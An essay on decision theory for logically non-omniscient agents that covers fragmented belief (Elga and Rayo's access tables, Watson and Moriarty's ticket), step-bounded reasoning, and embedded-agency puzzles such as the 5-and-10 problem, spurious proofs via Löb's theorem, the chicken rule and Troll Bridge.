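Zoe had all the information she needed to factor 8,051, but it seemed reasonable for her to bet as if the number might be prime before she found the factors. In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Elga and Rayo (2021) develop a decision theory for people in this position. In their opening case, Professor Moriarty gives Dr Watson a logic problem and threatens to set off a bomb unless Watson answers it correctly by noon. Experienced logicians would need hours to solve it, but noon is seconds away. Watson then learns that Moriarty has left the answer on a note within easy reach. He can read it with little effort or answer without it.

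Watson is obviously allowed to read the note. On the standard theory, however, he is already certain of the answer, because logic settles it, and he must maximize expected utility, the average value of an option's possible outcomes weighted by his credences. Reading the note takes effort and he expects to gain nothing from it, so the theory implies that he must not read it.

Allowing Watson to have incoherent credences would solve this problem, but then he could also be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny. Elga and Rayo want him to respect obvious entailments without having to respect remote ones. No single set of credences can guarantee this. Suppose that A₁ obviously entails A₂, A₂ obviously entails A₃, and so on up to Aₙ. If his credence never falls at an obvious step, then

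P(A₁) ≤ P(A₂) ≤ … ≤ P(Aₙ),

so it doesn't fall between A₁ and Aₙ either, however hard it is to see that one entails the other. Bjerring found the same trouble with worlds that contain no blatant inconsistencies. Elga and Rayo's solution is to give one person several sets of credences.

### Beliefs in fragments

The idea goes back to David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker. In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), Lewis recalls that he once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant to within 20 degrees, so these beliefs were inconsistent. Everything follows from a contradiction, yet he didn't believe everything, and he never believed the conjunction of the three claims. His beliefs were in overlapping fragments, and he relied on different ones in different situations. One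 fragment included the claim about the street, another included the claim about the railway, and both included the claim that the two were parallel. When he put the fragments together, he changed his mind and concluded that both ran northeast–southwest.

On Lewis's account, a person believes whatever is true according to at least one fragment. Even if each fragment contains all its own logical consequences, a conclusion that needs premises from two fragments may be in neither.

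This can happen when the fragments don't conflict. In an example from Bjerring and Tang (2023), in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, an agent knows in one fragment that it is raining, and in another that if it rains, AC Milan's game is off. Suppose the agent is Zoe. She thinks of the rain when she is choosing a coat, and of the waterlogged pitch when she is talking about football. Her weights in the two situations are:

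| Raining | Game off | Weight when choosing a coat | Weight when talking about football |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| yes | no | 0.7 | 0 |
| no | yes | 0 | 0.1 |
| no | no | 0 | 0.7 |

Both sets of credences are coherent. In each, Zoe is certain of one premise but has a credence of only 0.3 in the conclusion that the game is off.

What follows from what for her depends on the situation. When she is talking about football, "it is raining" subjectively entails "the game is off", because she has ruled out the second row. When she is choosing a coat, it doesn't, because the second row is open. There, though, the material conditional "if it is raining, the game is off" subjectively entails that the game is off, since the conditional is true in only one open row, the first. So in each fragment, the premise she lacks subjectively entails the conclusion. If she put the fragments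 together by keeping only the worlds that are open in both, only the first row would remain, and it would be epistemically necessary for her that the game is off.

Elga and Rayo represent such a person with an access table. The table pairs each choice condition, which is a type of situation in which she might have to choose, with a coherent probability function. She should maximize expected utility according to the function for the condition she is in. Zoe should therefore pay up to 30 cents in either of her conditions for a ticket that pays $1 if the game is off.

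A bookmaker could exploit this. While they are talking about football, he pays Zoe 25 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it is raining. Later, when she is choosing a coat, he sells her an identical ticket for 95 cents. The two tickets cancel out, so she has lost 70 cents whatever the weather. Elga and Rayo's rule permits both trades. Elga and Rayo follow Stalnaker, who thought that all of a person's actions can be rational even if no single view of the world guides them all. The loss gives Zoe a reason to join up her fragments, but it doesn't show that either trade was a mistake given the information she could use at the time. Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, says that one question such theories still have to answer is how to evaluate the rationality of fragmented believers.

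In one of Elga and Rayo's own examples, two people are trying to think of an English word that ends in "MT". Both know the word "dreamt" and can spell it. One writes it down, but the other is stuck, although she would immediately say yes if asked whether "dreamt" ends in "MT". In a companion paper, *Fragmentation and information access* (2019), they compare this to looking things up in a phone book. Computer hackers in the early 1980s prized directories sorted by number instead of by name. These had the same listings as an ordinary phone book, but only they let a hacker quickly find out whose number he had.

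Elga and Rayo disagree with Lewis about what such a person believes. While the second puzzler is stuck, her probability function assigns a low probability to the claim that "dreamt" is a word with that spelling. By Lewis's rule, she would be confident of this claim because of one condition and confident of its negation because of the other. Elga and Rayo instead attribute beliefs according to how she is disposed to behave across all her conditions, and on that basis she plainly believes that "dreamt" is a word.

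### How Watson thinks it through

To apply this to logic, Elga and Rayo adopt Stalnaker's view that people who seem ignorant of logic lack information about their words. There are possible worlds where people use "and" in some non-standard way, and Watson may leave some of these open. A sentence is salient for him when it is at the front of his mind. If he understands "not", "or" and "and", he must be certain that they work normally on the sentences that are salient in his present condition. For salient sentences A and B, this guarantees that:

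- P(not-A) = 1 − P(A).
- P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).
- P(A and B) is no higher than P(A) or P(B).

These requirements apply only to the sentences a person is attending to. She may attend to "it is windy and rainy" as a unit without attending to "it is rainy", and then she doesn't yet have to respect the entailment from the first to the second.

Even local coherence is demanding, as Dogramaci pointed out to Elga and Rayo. Suppose a poker player's credence is 4/52 that the next card is an ace, 13/52 that it is a heart, and 1/52 that it is both. If "it is an ace" and "it is a heart" are salient, local coherence requires her credence in "it is an ace or a heart" to be exactly 16/52. Few of us would call her irrational if it were slightly different. Elga and Rayo accept this and call theirs a toy model. They expect that what is obvious to real people is too messy for a neat mathematical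 description.

In their main example of logical thinking, Moriarty has an associate offer Watson a ticket for £5. It pays £100 if this sentence is true, where S is "it is sunny" and W is "it is windy":

((S and not-W) or S) and (not-(W and S) and ((S and W) or W)).

The sentence is a contradiction, but Watson can't see this at a glance. He works through it by attending to its parts. Each shift of attention puts him in a new choice condition, which makes some logical information obvious, and every probability function in his access table then conditionalizes on it. His train of thought might go like this:

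| Watson attends to | He becomes certain that |
|---|---|
| "S", "not-W" | "S and not-W" is true exactly when both are |
| "S and not-W", "S" | "(S and not-W) or S" is true exactly when "S" is |
| "S", "W" | "S and W" and "W and S" are each true exactly when both parts are |
| "S and W", "W" | "(S and W) or W" is true exactly when "W" is |
| The remaining parts | The whole sentence is true only if "S" and "W" are true and "W and S" isn't |

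The last line conflicts with the third, so his credence in the whole sentence is now 0, and he refuses the ticket.

Expected utility also determines whether he should have started thinking. Suppose his credence in the sentence is 0.4 at first. Buying the ticket immediately is worth 0.4 × £100 − £5 = £35 to him. Suppose also that he expects thinking to show him whether the sentence is true, and that he counts the effort as a loss of £1. He would then buy the ticket only if the sentence turned out to be true. Thinking first is therefore worth 0.4 × £95 − £1 = £37, so he should think before buying.

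Pettigrew used the same kind of calculation to judge whether a person should work something out. Elga and Rayo also apply it to each choice of what to think about next. Midway through, Watson could turn to a fresh part of the sentence, go back over an old one, or dwell on a childhood memory. If he values the money enough and thinks that only the fresh part is likely to teach him something, he should turn to that. Elga and Rayo acknowledge that their rule faces the same threat of regress as Pettigrew's principle. They treat it as a standard for judging Watson's choices from outside, and don't expect him to do the calculation himself.

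### A logic student with one fragment too few

Bjerring and Tang object that Watson is still omniscient within each fragment. Suppose he has taken a logic course and learned the rules that govern "and", "or" and "not" in all sentences. If he is certain of these rules while he looks at Moriarty's ticket, every world he leaves open in that condition obeys the ordinary truth tables. The sentence is false in all those worlds, so he should give it a credence of 0 without having to think. More generally, a fragment that contains some premises and the rules of inference already contains every conclusion that the rules yield.

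A defender could put the general rules in a different fragment from the sentence, but a student doesn't forget what "and" means in general when she starts an exercise. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* quotes a similar complaint by Soysal, who says that chess players still know the rules and the position while they play. If the defender can separate any two pieces of information, Watson may fail to draw even the simplest inference, and the theory no longer guarantees that he is competent.

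It might be better to say that Watson knows the general rule without recognising each sentence it covers. Bjerring and Tang can't see what would explain this failure if he understands the sentences. They also consider treating his knowledge of the rule as a tendency to make the right inferences, which need not amount to certainty of a general claim. This seems the most promising reply, and it suits a theory that attributes beliefs to people based on their behaviour. But as they say, people can have the tendency and also know the general claim. Elga and Rayo would still have to explain why a student who has the claim in mind can't see at once that Moriarty's sentence is false.

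### Reasoning in a limited number of steps

In *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, Skipper and Bjerring give each agent a single set of credences and define her logical competence by how she can change them. They think earlier theories demand either too much logical competence, as Garber's does, or too little, as Hacking's does. Hacking sets no minimum, so a person who hasn't noticed that "it is sunny and windy" entails "it is sunny" breaks none of his rules. He hoped to criticise such people by imagining them betting against a bookmaker who knows no more than they do, but Ellery Eells observed that this bookmaker would miss the same incoherence.

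Theories with impossible worlds face the dilemma that Bjerring described, and letting the worlds obey a weaker logic only makes the agent omniscient about that logic instead. Skipper and Bjerring accept that the dilemma is unavoidable if we consider only the agent's credences at one time.

They therefore measure an agent's resources by n, the number of inferences she can make using a fixed list of simple rules. A n-entails B when she can derive B from A in at most n steps. If her only rule lets her infer either part of a conjunction from the whole, then "(A and B) and (A and B)" 2-entails A but doesn't 1-entail it. Each step is obvious, but a sequence of obvious steps doesn't count as a single obvious step, so the chain of inequalities that caused the problem for Watson doesn't arise.

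Skipper and Bjerring allow any set of sentences to be an impossible world, including an incomplete one that leaves some sentences without a truth value. When the agent reasons, she adds to each of these worlds some of the sentences that follow there within n steps, and the world keeps its weight. They prove three results about an agent who can take n steps:

- If A n-entails B and her credence in A is x, she can reason her way to a credence of at least x in B.
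- If the rules prove A from no premises within n steps, she can reason her way to certainty of A.
- If A n-entails B, she can reason her way to P(B|A) = 1.

In the last result, conditional certainty is something she can achieve by reasoning. Before she reasons, she may leave open a world where A is true and B has no truth value. After she reasons, B is true in every world she leaves open where A is true.

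Franz Berto and Mark Jago object that this describes what she can infer, not what she ought to infer. Skipper and Bjerring doubt that a formal theory should demand particular inferences, since an agent who made every inference she could would clutter her mind, as Harman warned. They add that if an agent ought to do only what she can, her abilities limit what rationality can require of her. Elga and Rayo's rule is more informative here, since it implies that these particular steps are worth taking for Watson with £5 at stake.

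Moriarty's ticket is also a problem for the model. Reasoning only adds sentences to a world, so it cannot lower any credence. If Watson can take enough steps, he can become certain of the sentence's negation. But in the worlds where he had counted the sentence as true, both are now true, and these worlds keep their weight of 0.4. His credence in the sentence is still 0.4, so he will buy the ticket if he bets by that number. An obvious repair is to delete any world that comes to contain both a sentence and its negation, and to scale up the weights of the rest. The first result would then have to compare her credence in B with her credence in A *after* the reasoning, because the deletions might lower both.

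### Two or three facts, but not eight

The checkmate that Schwarz failed to see coming is a good test for both theories. He had trouble accessing what he knew, rather than being ignorant. He already knew that each move leading to the checkmate was possible, and we can't plausibly say that he was ignorant about words, as we might for a logic puzzle.

Elga and Rayo would agree, since the phone book example illustrates the same point. But within any one of their choice conditions, the agent automatically combines everything they are certain of, so Elga and Rayo can represent Schwarz's blunder only by dividing up his knowledge of the position. If each fact had its own fragment, he couldn't combine even two. The division must let him combine two or three facts but not seven or eight, and Schwarz knows of no fragmentation model that accounts for this.

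An access table can reproduce the pattern if the fragments overlap. Suppose that a mate depends on eight facts and that a player can use any three of them together. There are 56 ways to choose three facts from eight, so we can give him 56 conditions, each of which makes him certain of a different three. He will then never see the mate. This describes his limitation without explaining it, and Elga and Rayo warn against tables so detailed that they merely list a person's dispositions. Saying that he can hold only three facts in mind at once would explain more, but that is a claim about how his mind works, and they want access tables to be neutral about that.

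Elga and Rayo's account of thinking also makes Watson too good at chess. Whatever he learns by attending to a sentence stays available to him in every condition. If chess facts worked the same way, a player who considered eight of them in turn would end up with all eight available. Elga and Rayo assume perfect memory only for simplicity, but they would have to drop this assumption to describe a player who has lost track of the first fact by the time he reaches the last.

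Skipper and Bjerring's model fits these numbers more easily. Joining two or three facts takes one or two steps, and joining seven or eight takes six or seven, so any n from 2 to 5 gives the right result. Their incomplete worlds also help answer Schwarz's question about what impossible situation he had in mind when he thought his move was safe. It could be one where the bishop can move as he knows it can, but the sentence "I can be mated in two" has no truth value.

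But counting steps doesn't explain other failures of access. In another of Elga and Rayo's examples, Jack can't remember who lives in apartment 23-H. Yet when somebody asks how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately replies that she is the person in 23-H. Both questions concern the same fact, and neither requires a longer inference than the other. Schwarz's own suggestions, that information may be badly indexed or in the wrong format, explain Jack's case much better.

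*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* looks for the explanation in how a system processes its representations. It starts from Stalnaker's example of a machine that takes in two whole numbers. One component computes whether the first number is odd or even, and another does the same for the second. Their results settle whether the sum is odd, but the machine can't act on this until somebody adds a third component that compares the results. The article then describes a machine that can detect that one formula entails a second, and that the second entails a third, but not that the first entails the third. This avoids Bjerring and Tang's objection, because the machine has both results but not everything that follows from them. But this kind of explanation doesn't determine what credence Watson should have in Moriarty's sentence while he is still working on it, so he would still need a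 theory like Elga and Rayo's to decide whether to pay £5 for the ticket.

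## Five dollars or ten, and what follows from an act one will not perform

What an agent will do next is a fact that, unlike a digit of π, depends on her decision. To decide well, she has to ask what would follow from acts she may never perform. Suppose a computer program can take a $5 note or a $10 note and is designed only to maximize its money. It should take the $10, but *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains why this is harder to guarantee than it looks if the program can reason about its own code.

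Suppose the program is somehow certain that it will take the $5. The material conditional "I take the $10 ⊃ I get nothing" is false only if the program takes the $10 and gets something. It gives that no credence, so its credence in the conditional is 1. But its conditional credence is

P(nothing|ten) = P(ten and nothing) / P(ten) = 0/0.

In the finite case, certainty of the material conditional matched conditional certainty only when the supposition had positive probability. Here the supposition that the program takes the $10 has probability zero. If the program has also ruled out every world where it takes the $10, then "I take the $10" subjectively entails "I get nothing", "I get $10" and "I get a million dollars", because no open world makes "I take the $10" true.

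The two readings lead to different behaviour. A program that chooses by material conditionals is certain that taking the $5 brings $5. If it happens to consult the bad conditional, it is also certain that taking the $10 brings nothing, so it takes the $5, as it was certain it would. A program that chooses by conditional credences has no value for the $10 to compare with $5, because its credences conditional on taking the $10 are 0/0. It can't finish the calculation unless its programmers have told it what to do in that case.

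The readings also differ when the program is almost certain that it won't take the $10, as they did for Zoe's hen and dog. Suppose its credence that it will take the $10 is 0.01, and it is sure that it would then have the $10. P(nothing|ten) is 0, but its credence in the material conditional "if ten, then nothing" is 0.99.

People can make strange predictions about acts they know they won't perform. Someone who is about to take the $10 might say she would have to be blind to take the $5. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this does her no harm, because she still thinks taking the $5 would be worse, and so she takes the $10. The program makes its absurd prediction about the better note, so it takes the $5 and never tests the prediction.

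### A proof that makes itself true

A reasonable-looking program can become certain through its own reasoning that it will take the $5, though no sensible programmer would build that certainty in. Demski and Garrabrant describe one that knows its own code and that it will get whichever note it takes. It spends a long time looking for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Surprisingly, it always finds such a proof if given enough time.

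The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. If Peano arithmetic, or a similar system, can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true", it can prove P itself. Such a system can therefore prove that its proofs of a claim are reliable only if it can prove the claim anyway. For example, a system that could prove that it contains no proof of 0 = 1 would also prove 0 = 1. This is Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

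Now let P be "if the program takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets nothing".

1. Suppose there is a proof of P.
2. The program will find it and, since 5 is greater than 0, take the $5.
3. It then gets $5, so the first half of P is true. It doesn't take the $10, so the second half is also true, as a material conditional whose "if" part is false.
4. So if there is a proof of P, P is true.
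5. This reasoning uses only facts about the code, so the program's own system can prove step 4. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove P.
6. The program finds the proof and takes the $5.

Every step is valid. The program takes the $5 because it has proved that taking the $10 brings nothing, and this is true only because it takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Thinking for longer doesn't help, because that is how the program finds the proof.

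The program may still go wrong without the rule that makes it take the $5 whenever it finds a suitable proof. Suppose it instead looks for any proof about what the two acts bring, starting with the shortest, and takes whichever note comes out better. With the original payment rule, it will take the $10, because the genuine proof is very short. But if we replace that rule with an equivalent one that is harder to predict, the genuine proof gets longer, while a spurious proof, which can also be short, hardly does. The program may then find the spurious proof first.

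Logical omniscience makes the problem unavoidable. A program's action follows logically from its code and inputs, so a coherent agent that knows both must already be certain of what it will do. But giving up omniscience doesn't by itself solve the problem, because the program above is far from omniscient and a single proof was enough to cause it.

### What a decision implies by the agent's own lights

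In Jessica Taylor's subjective implication decision theory, an agent considers what each act implies according to the agent's own beliefs. The program believes that it runs on a certain computer. If the program chooses the $10, so does the computer, and if the computer chooses it, the program gets $10. So choosing the $10 implies getting $10. By similar reasoning, choosing the $5 implies getting $5, so the program takes the $10.

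These implications are material conditionals, as Taylor (2020) makes clear in *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals*. She connects them with a view she calls counterfactual nonrealism, on which there is no fact about what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. Before it acts, the agent doesn't know what it will do, and it picks the act with the best guaranteed result. The theory therefore needs subjective entailment, defined by open worlds, which is useful as long as the agent leaves open at least one world for each act. Once the agent knows what it will do, every conditional about the other acts is trivially true. Taylor accepts that this makes it hard for one agent to judge another's choice, since an observer who has worked out what the other will do can no longer learn anything from the conditionals.

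It also leaves the theory open to spurious proofs, as Taylor realised after she first presented it. Her remedy was to make the agent "play chicken with the universe" by immediately performing any act that it proves it won't perform. This blocks the argument at step 2 and so protects the open worlds that the theory needs. Even if there is a proof of P, the program would take the $10 if it had also proved that it wouldn't. To rule that out, its system would have to prove that it contains no such proof, and so prove its own consistency.

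Taylor originally said that her theory differed from evidential decision theory, under which an agent should choose the act with the highest expected value conditional on performing it. A reader asked why, since the two theories agreed on all her examples and seemed to reach their answers similarly. In one example, two identical computers each choose whether to cooperate. Each gets 10 if the other cooperates, plus 1 if it defects itself. Each believes that the other will do whatever it does, so cooperating implies 10 and defecting implies 1, and under both theories it should cooperate. Under causal decision theory, which considers only an act's effects, it should defect.

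The reader also asked about a case now usually called XOR blackmail. A woman receives a letter from an honest and accurate predictor, who sent it because either her house has termites or she will pay him $1,000, but not both. Termites would cost her a million dollars. For her, "I pay" subjectively entails that there are no termites, and "I don't pay" entails that there are. Under evidential decision theory, she should pay, although paying has no effect on whether she has termites. Taylor replied that her own theory also recommends paying. She agreed that the two theories were quite similar and corrected her text, adding that evidential decision theory has potential problems when an agent is sure of what it will do.

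Taylor was right to give way. Conditional certainty and subjective entailment coincide when an agent has finitely many open worlds, all with positive weight, and each act is open. The theories must therefore agree wherever each act's result is certain. If the results are uncertain, the evidential theory can average them, but a rule about implications needs something more. Both theories fail if an act has probability 0, because the evidential theory assigns the act no value and Taylor's assigns it every value at once.

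By 2020 Taylor preferred another approach. Suppose a program is certain that its code is A and that A takes the $5. To suppose that it takes the $10, it has to give up one of these beliefs. It could keep believing that its code is A and imagine A taking the $10, but then it has to reason about an impossible world. Taylor would have it give up the belief that its code is A, because a program that took the $10 would have different code and would have found this out when it inspected itself. A proof about A then has no bearing on what follows from taking the $10, and the program no longer needs the chicken rule.

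A commenter objected that worlds where the code is different may also differ in other ways. Imagine a program that has faced this choice many times and has always taken the $10. To consider taking the $5, it must imagine a program that would do so despite the same history. Such programs might exist mainly in worlds where choices like this are rare and the other note usually turns out to be worth $100. The program might then take the $5 for a very bad reason. Taylor replied that it is stranger still to imagine a program that maximises its money yet takes the worse note. This is a fair point against the alternative, but it doesn't explain why an agent should base an ordinary choice on strange worlds. Her approach also needs credences on suppositions of probability 0, which Popper functions provide. It identifies a belief that the agent should give up, but not what should replace it.

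### A small chance of every act

Another response is to ensure that no act has probability 0. Taylor had noticed earlier, in *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles*, that certainty about taking the $5 is extremely unstable. If the program assigns a probability of even 0.001 to taking the $10, and knows how the notes work, its expected gain given that it takes the $10 is $10, so it switches. She used this to design a version of evidential decision theory that always takes the $10.

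A positive probability makes the conditional credence well defined but not necessarily sensible. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that is confident it will take the left-hand path. It could go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, in which case it would be insane, with many other bad results. It therefore has no credence in going right while sane, so "I go right" subjectively entails disaster, and its credence in disaster conditional on going right is 1. Both readings of entailment give this result, but neither helps the agent judge whether the right-hand path is any good. If the agent always goes left because of this reasoning, there is a flaw in how it decides.

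The agent could instead try each act occasionally and learn from the results. It must not be able to predict when it will experiment, or it may treat those occasions as special and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. But even unpredictable experiments can mislead. Suppose an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its code. If the agent steals only as a rare random experiment, the theft may go unpredicted and unpunished, but if it were generally disposed to steal, the interviewer would reject it. Experiments therefore show what happens when the agent performs an act at random, which can differ from what would happen if it performed the act as a matter of policy.

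Demski (2026), in *Coherent Care*, returns to the difficulty that an agent with accurate beliefs about itself gives probability 0 to acts it won't choose. He considers three repairs. One is for the agent never to choose an act with probability 0, but then a bad starting opinion could exclude a good act for no reason. Another is to require accurate beliefs only about matters other than the agent's own acts, along with accurate credences conditional on each act. This second repair gives the right answer for the two notes, but mostly by assuming it.

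The third repair supposes that the agent's hand trembles, so that it performs every act with at least some small probability, and then lets that probability shrink towards 0. The expected gain from taking the $10 is $10 however small the probability is, so it is also $10 in the limit. This gives a conditional value even where the ratio is 0/0. Demski thinks it a good option because it resembles what an agent could learn by experience. However, the answer still depends on what else happens when the hand trembles. If the agent's fingers slip, the $10 note is still worth $10, but a tremble caused by a cosmic ray would bring back the problem of the two paths.

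### A troll that punishes bad reasons

Demski (2021), in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, still argues for using conditional expectations. He says he can construct a Dutch book against any agent whose expectations about what *would* happen if it performed an act differ from its expectations conditional on performing it. He also gives an example in which such a difference could last forever. A small box contains $1, and a large box contains $10 if a perfect predictor expects the agent to take only the large box. The agent takes only the large box and gets $10. If it considers only physical causes, it concludes that taking both boxes would have brought $11. Taking both never yields more than $1, but the agent may never discover its mistake because it concerns an act the agent didn't perform.

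We can compare the kinds of conditional by imagining tickets on "if the program takes the $10, it gets nothing", each of which pays $1 if the conditional is true:

| What the ticket is on | Program takes the $5 | Program takes the $10 and gets $10 |
|---|---|---|
| The material conditional | Pays $1 | Pays nothing |
| A conditional bet | Buyer gets her money back | Pays nothing |
| What would have happened | No observation settles it | Pays nothing |

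The conditional bet seems the most sensible of the three, because it doesn't pay the buyer when the "if" part is false, and it doesn't make her wait on a question that may never be settled.

But an argument due to Sam Eisenstat, which *Troll Bridge* (Demski 2019) presents as a story, raises a problem for conditional expectations. An agent wants to cross a bridge guarded by a troll, who will blow it up if the agent crosses for a dumb reason. Crossing safely is worth 10, being blown up is worth −10, and staying put is worth 0. The agent is certain of anything it can prove. It follows a version of the chicken rule, crossing if its credence that it will cross is 0 and staying if its credence that it will stay is 0. Otherwise it picks the act with the higher conditional expectation, and stays if there is a tie. The chicken rule counts as a dumb reason to cross.

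Let Q be "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

1. Suppose there is a proof of Q, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. The agent is certain of Q, so if its credence in crossing is positive, its expectation given crossing is −10. That is worse than 0, so it would have stayed.
3. It must therefore have crossed because its credence in crossing was 0. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
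4. So if there is a proof of Q, Q is true. The agent's system can prove this, so by Löb's theorem it can prove Q.

The agent becomes certain that crossing means disaster, so it doesn't cross. It seems it could have crossed safely. If it thought there was one chance in a million that it would cross for a dumb reason, crossing should have been worth 10 × 0.999999 − 10 × 0.000001 = 9.99998. The agent would still refuse even if an explosion were worth only −0.000001.

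The two readings of entailment came apart for the notes because the act had probability 0. At the bridge, the chicken rule keeps the probability of crossing positive, so the readings agree again. The agent has proved Q, so it gives no credence to crossing safely, and

P(−10|cross) = 1 − 0 / P(cross) = 1.

Conditional certainty here is exactly the subjective entailment that the evidential theory needs, and it leads the agent to the wrong choice.

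One reader thought the agent's reasoning perfectly sane. In an earlier version of the story, the agent acts only on proofs, and the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and arithmetic is inconsistent. An agent that crossed would have proved that crossing was a good idea, and so proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do. Demski agrees that it makes sense for this agent to stay, since it can't weigh risks, but he objects to its certainty that the bridge would explode. A chess player considering a surprising move has to work out its consequences before deciding whether it is insane. If she started by assuming that only an insane player would make the move, and that such a player would also play the rest of the game badly, she might reject a good move just because she wasn't going to make it.

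The argument still applies to agents that learn or have limited reasoning, because it needs only an agent that accepts the proofs it finds and eventually finds this one. Demski considers an agent that sometimes experiments and that uses logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to arithmetic statements and revising them day by day. It might cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, then find the proof and never choose to cross again. Probabilities do help with a related problem. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies when agents keep their properties over time. Löb's theorem was a serious obstacle to earlier results about agents that must prove their acts meet some standard, and the paper sketches positive results for agents that maximise expected utility. But probabilities don't solve the bridge problem for an agent that must give probability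 1 to whatever it proves.

Taylor's theory has the same problem. It needs the chicken rule to prevent spurious proofs, but the troll can punish an agent for using that rule. Taylor acknowledges that Troll Bridge is a problem for approaches that rely on it.

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski proposes keeping the two kinds of expectation equal in real situations without calculating one from the other. The agent chooses by its expectation of what would happen if it crossed, which may be 10. If it has proved Q, as we suppose in step 2, its conditional expectation is −10, but the expectation it acts on can stay at 10. It may therefore cross because crossing looks worthwhile, so the troll has no reason to blow up the bridge and step 3 fails. With no proof of Q, the conditional expectation can also be 10. The two expectations differ only under a supposition that turns out to be false,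 so there is no Dutch book.

This needs a kind of conditional that neither subjective entailment nor the ratio supplies, and Demski admits that he hasn't yet constructed one. An agent built to expect 10 from crossing whatever it learned would also walk onto bridges that really do explode. He suggests some constraints, for example that the agent's expectation for an act it performs must match what happens. He also considers a new kind of conditional bet whose price wouldn't have to respond to proofs. Philosophers who reject the ratio as a definition of conditional probability usually still accept the value it gives when the supposition has positive probability. With Demski's new bets, however, an agent could give crossing a positive probability, prove that crossing leads to disaster, and still not be certain of disaster given that it crosses.
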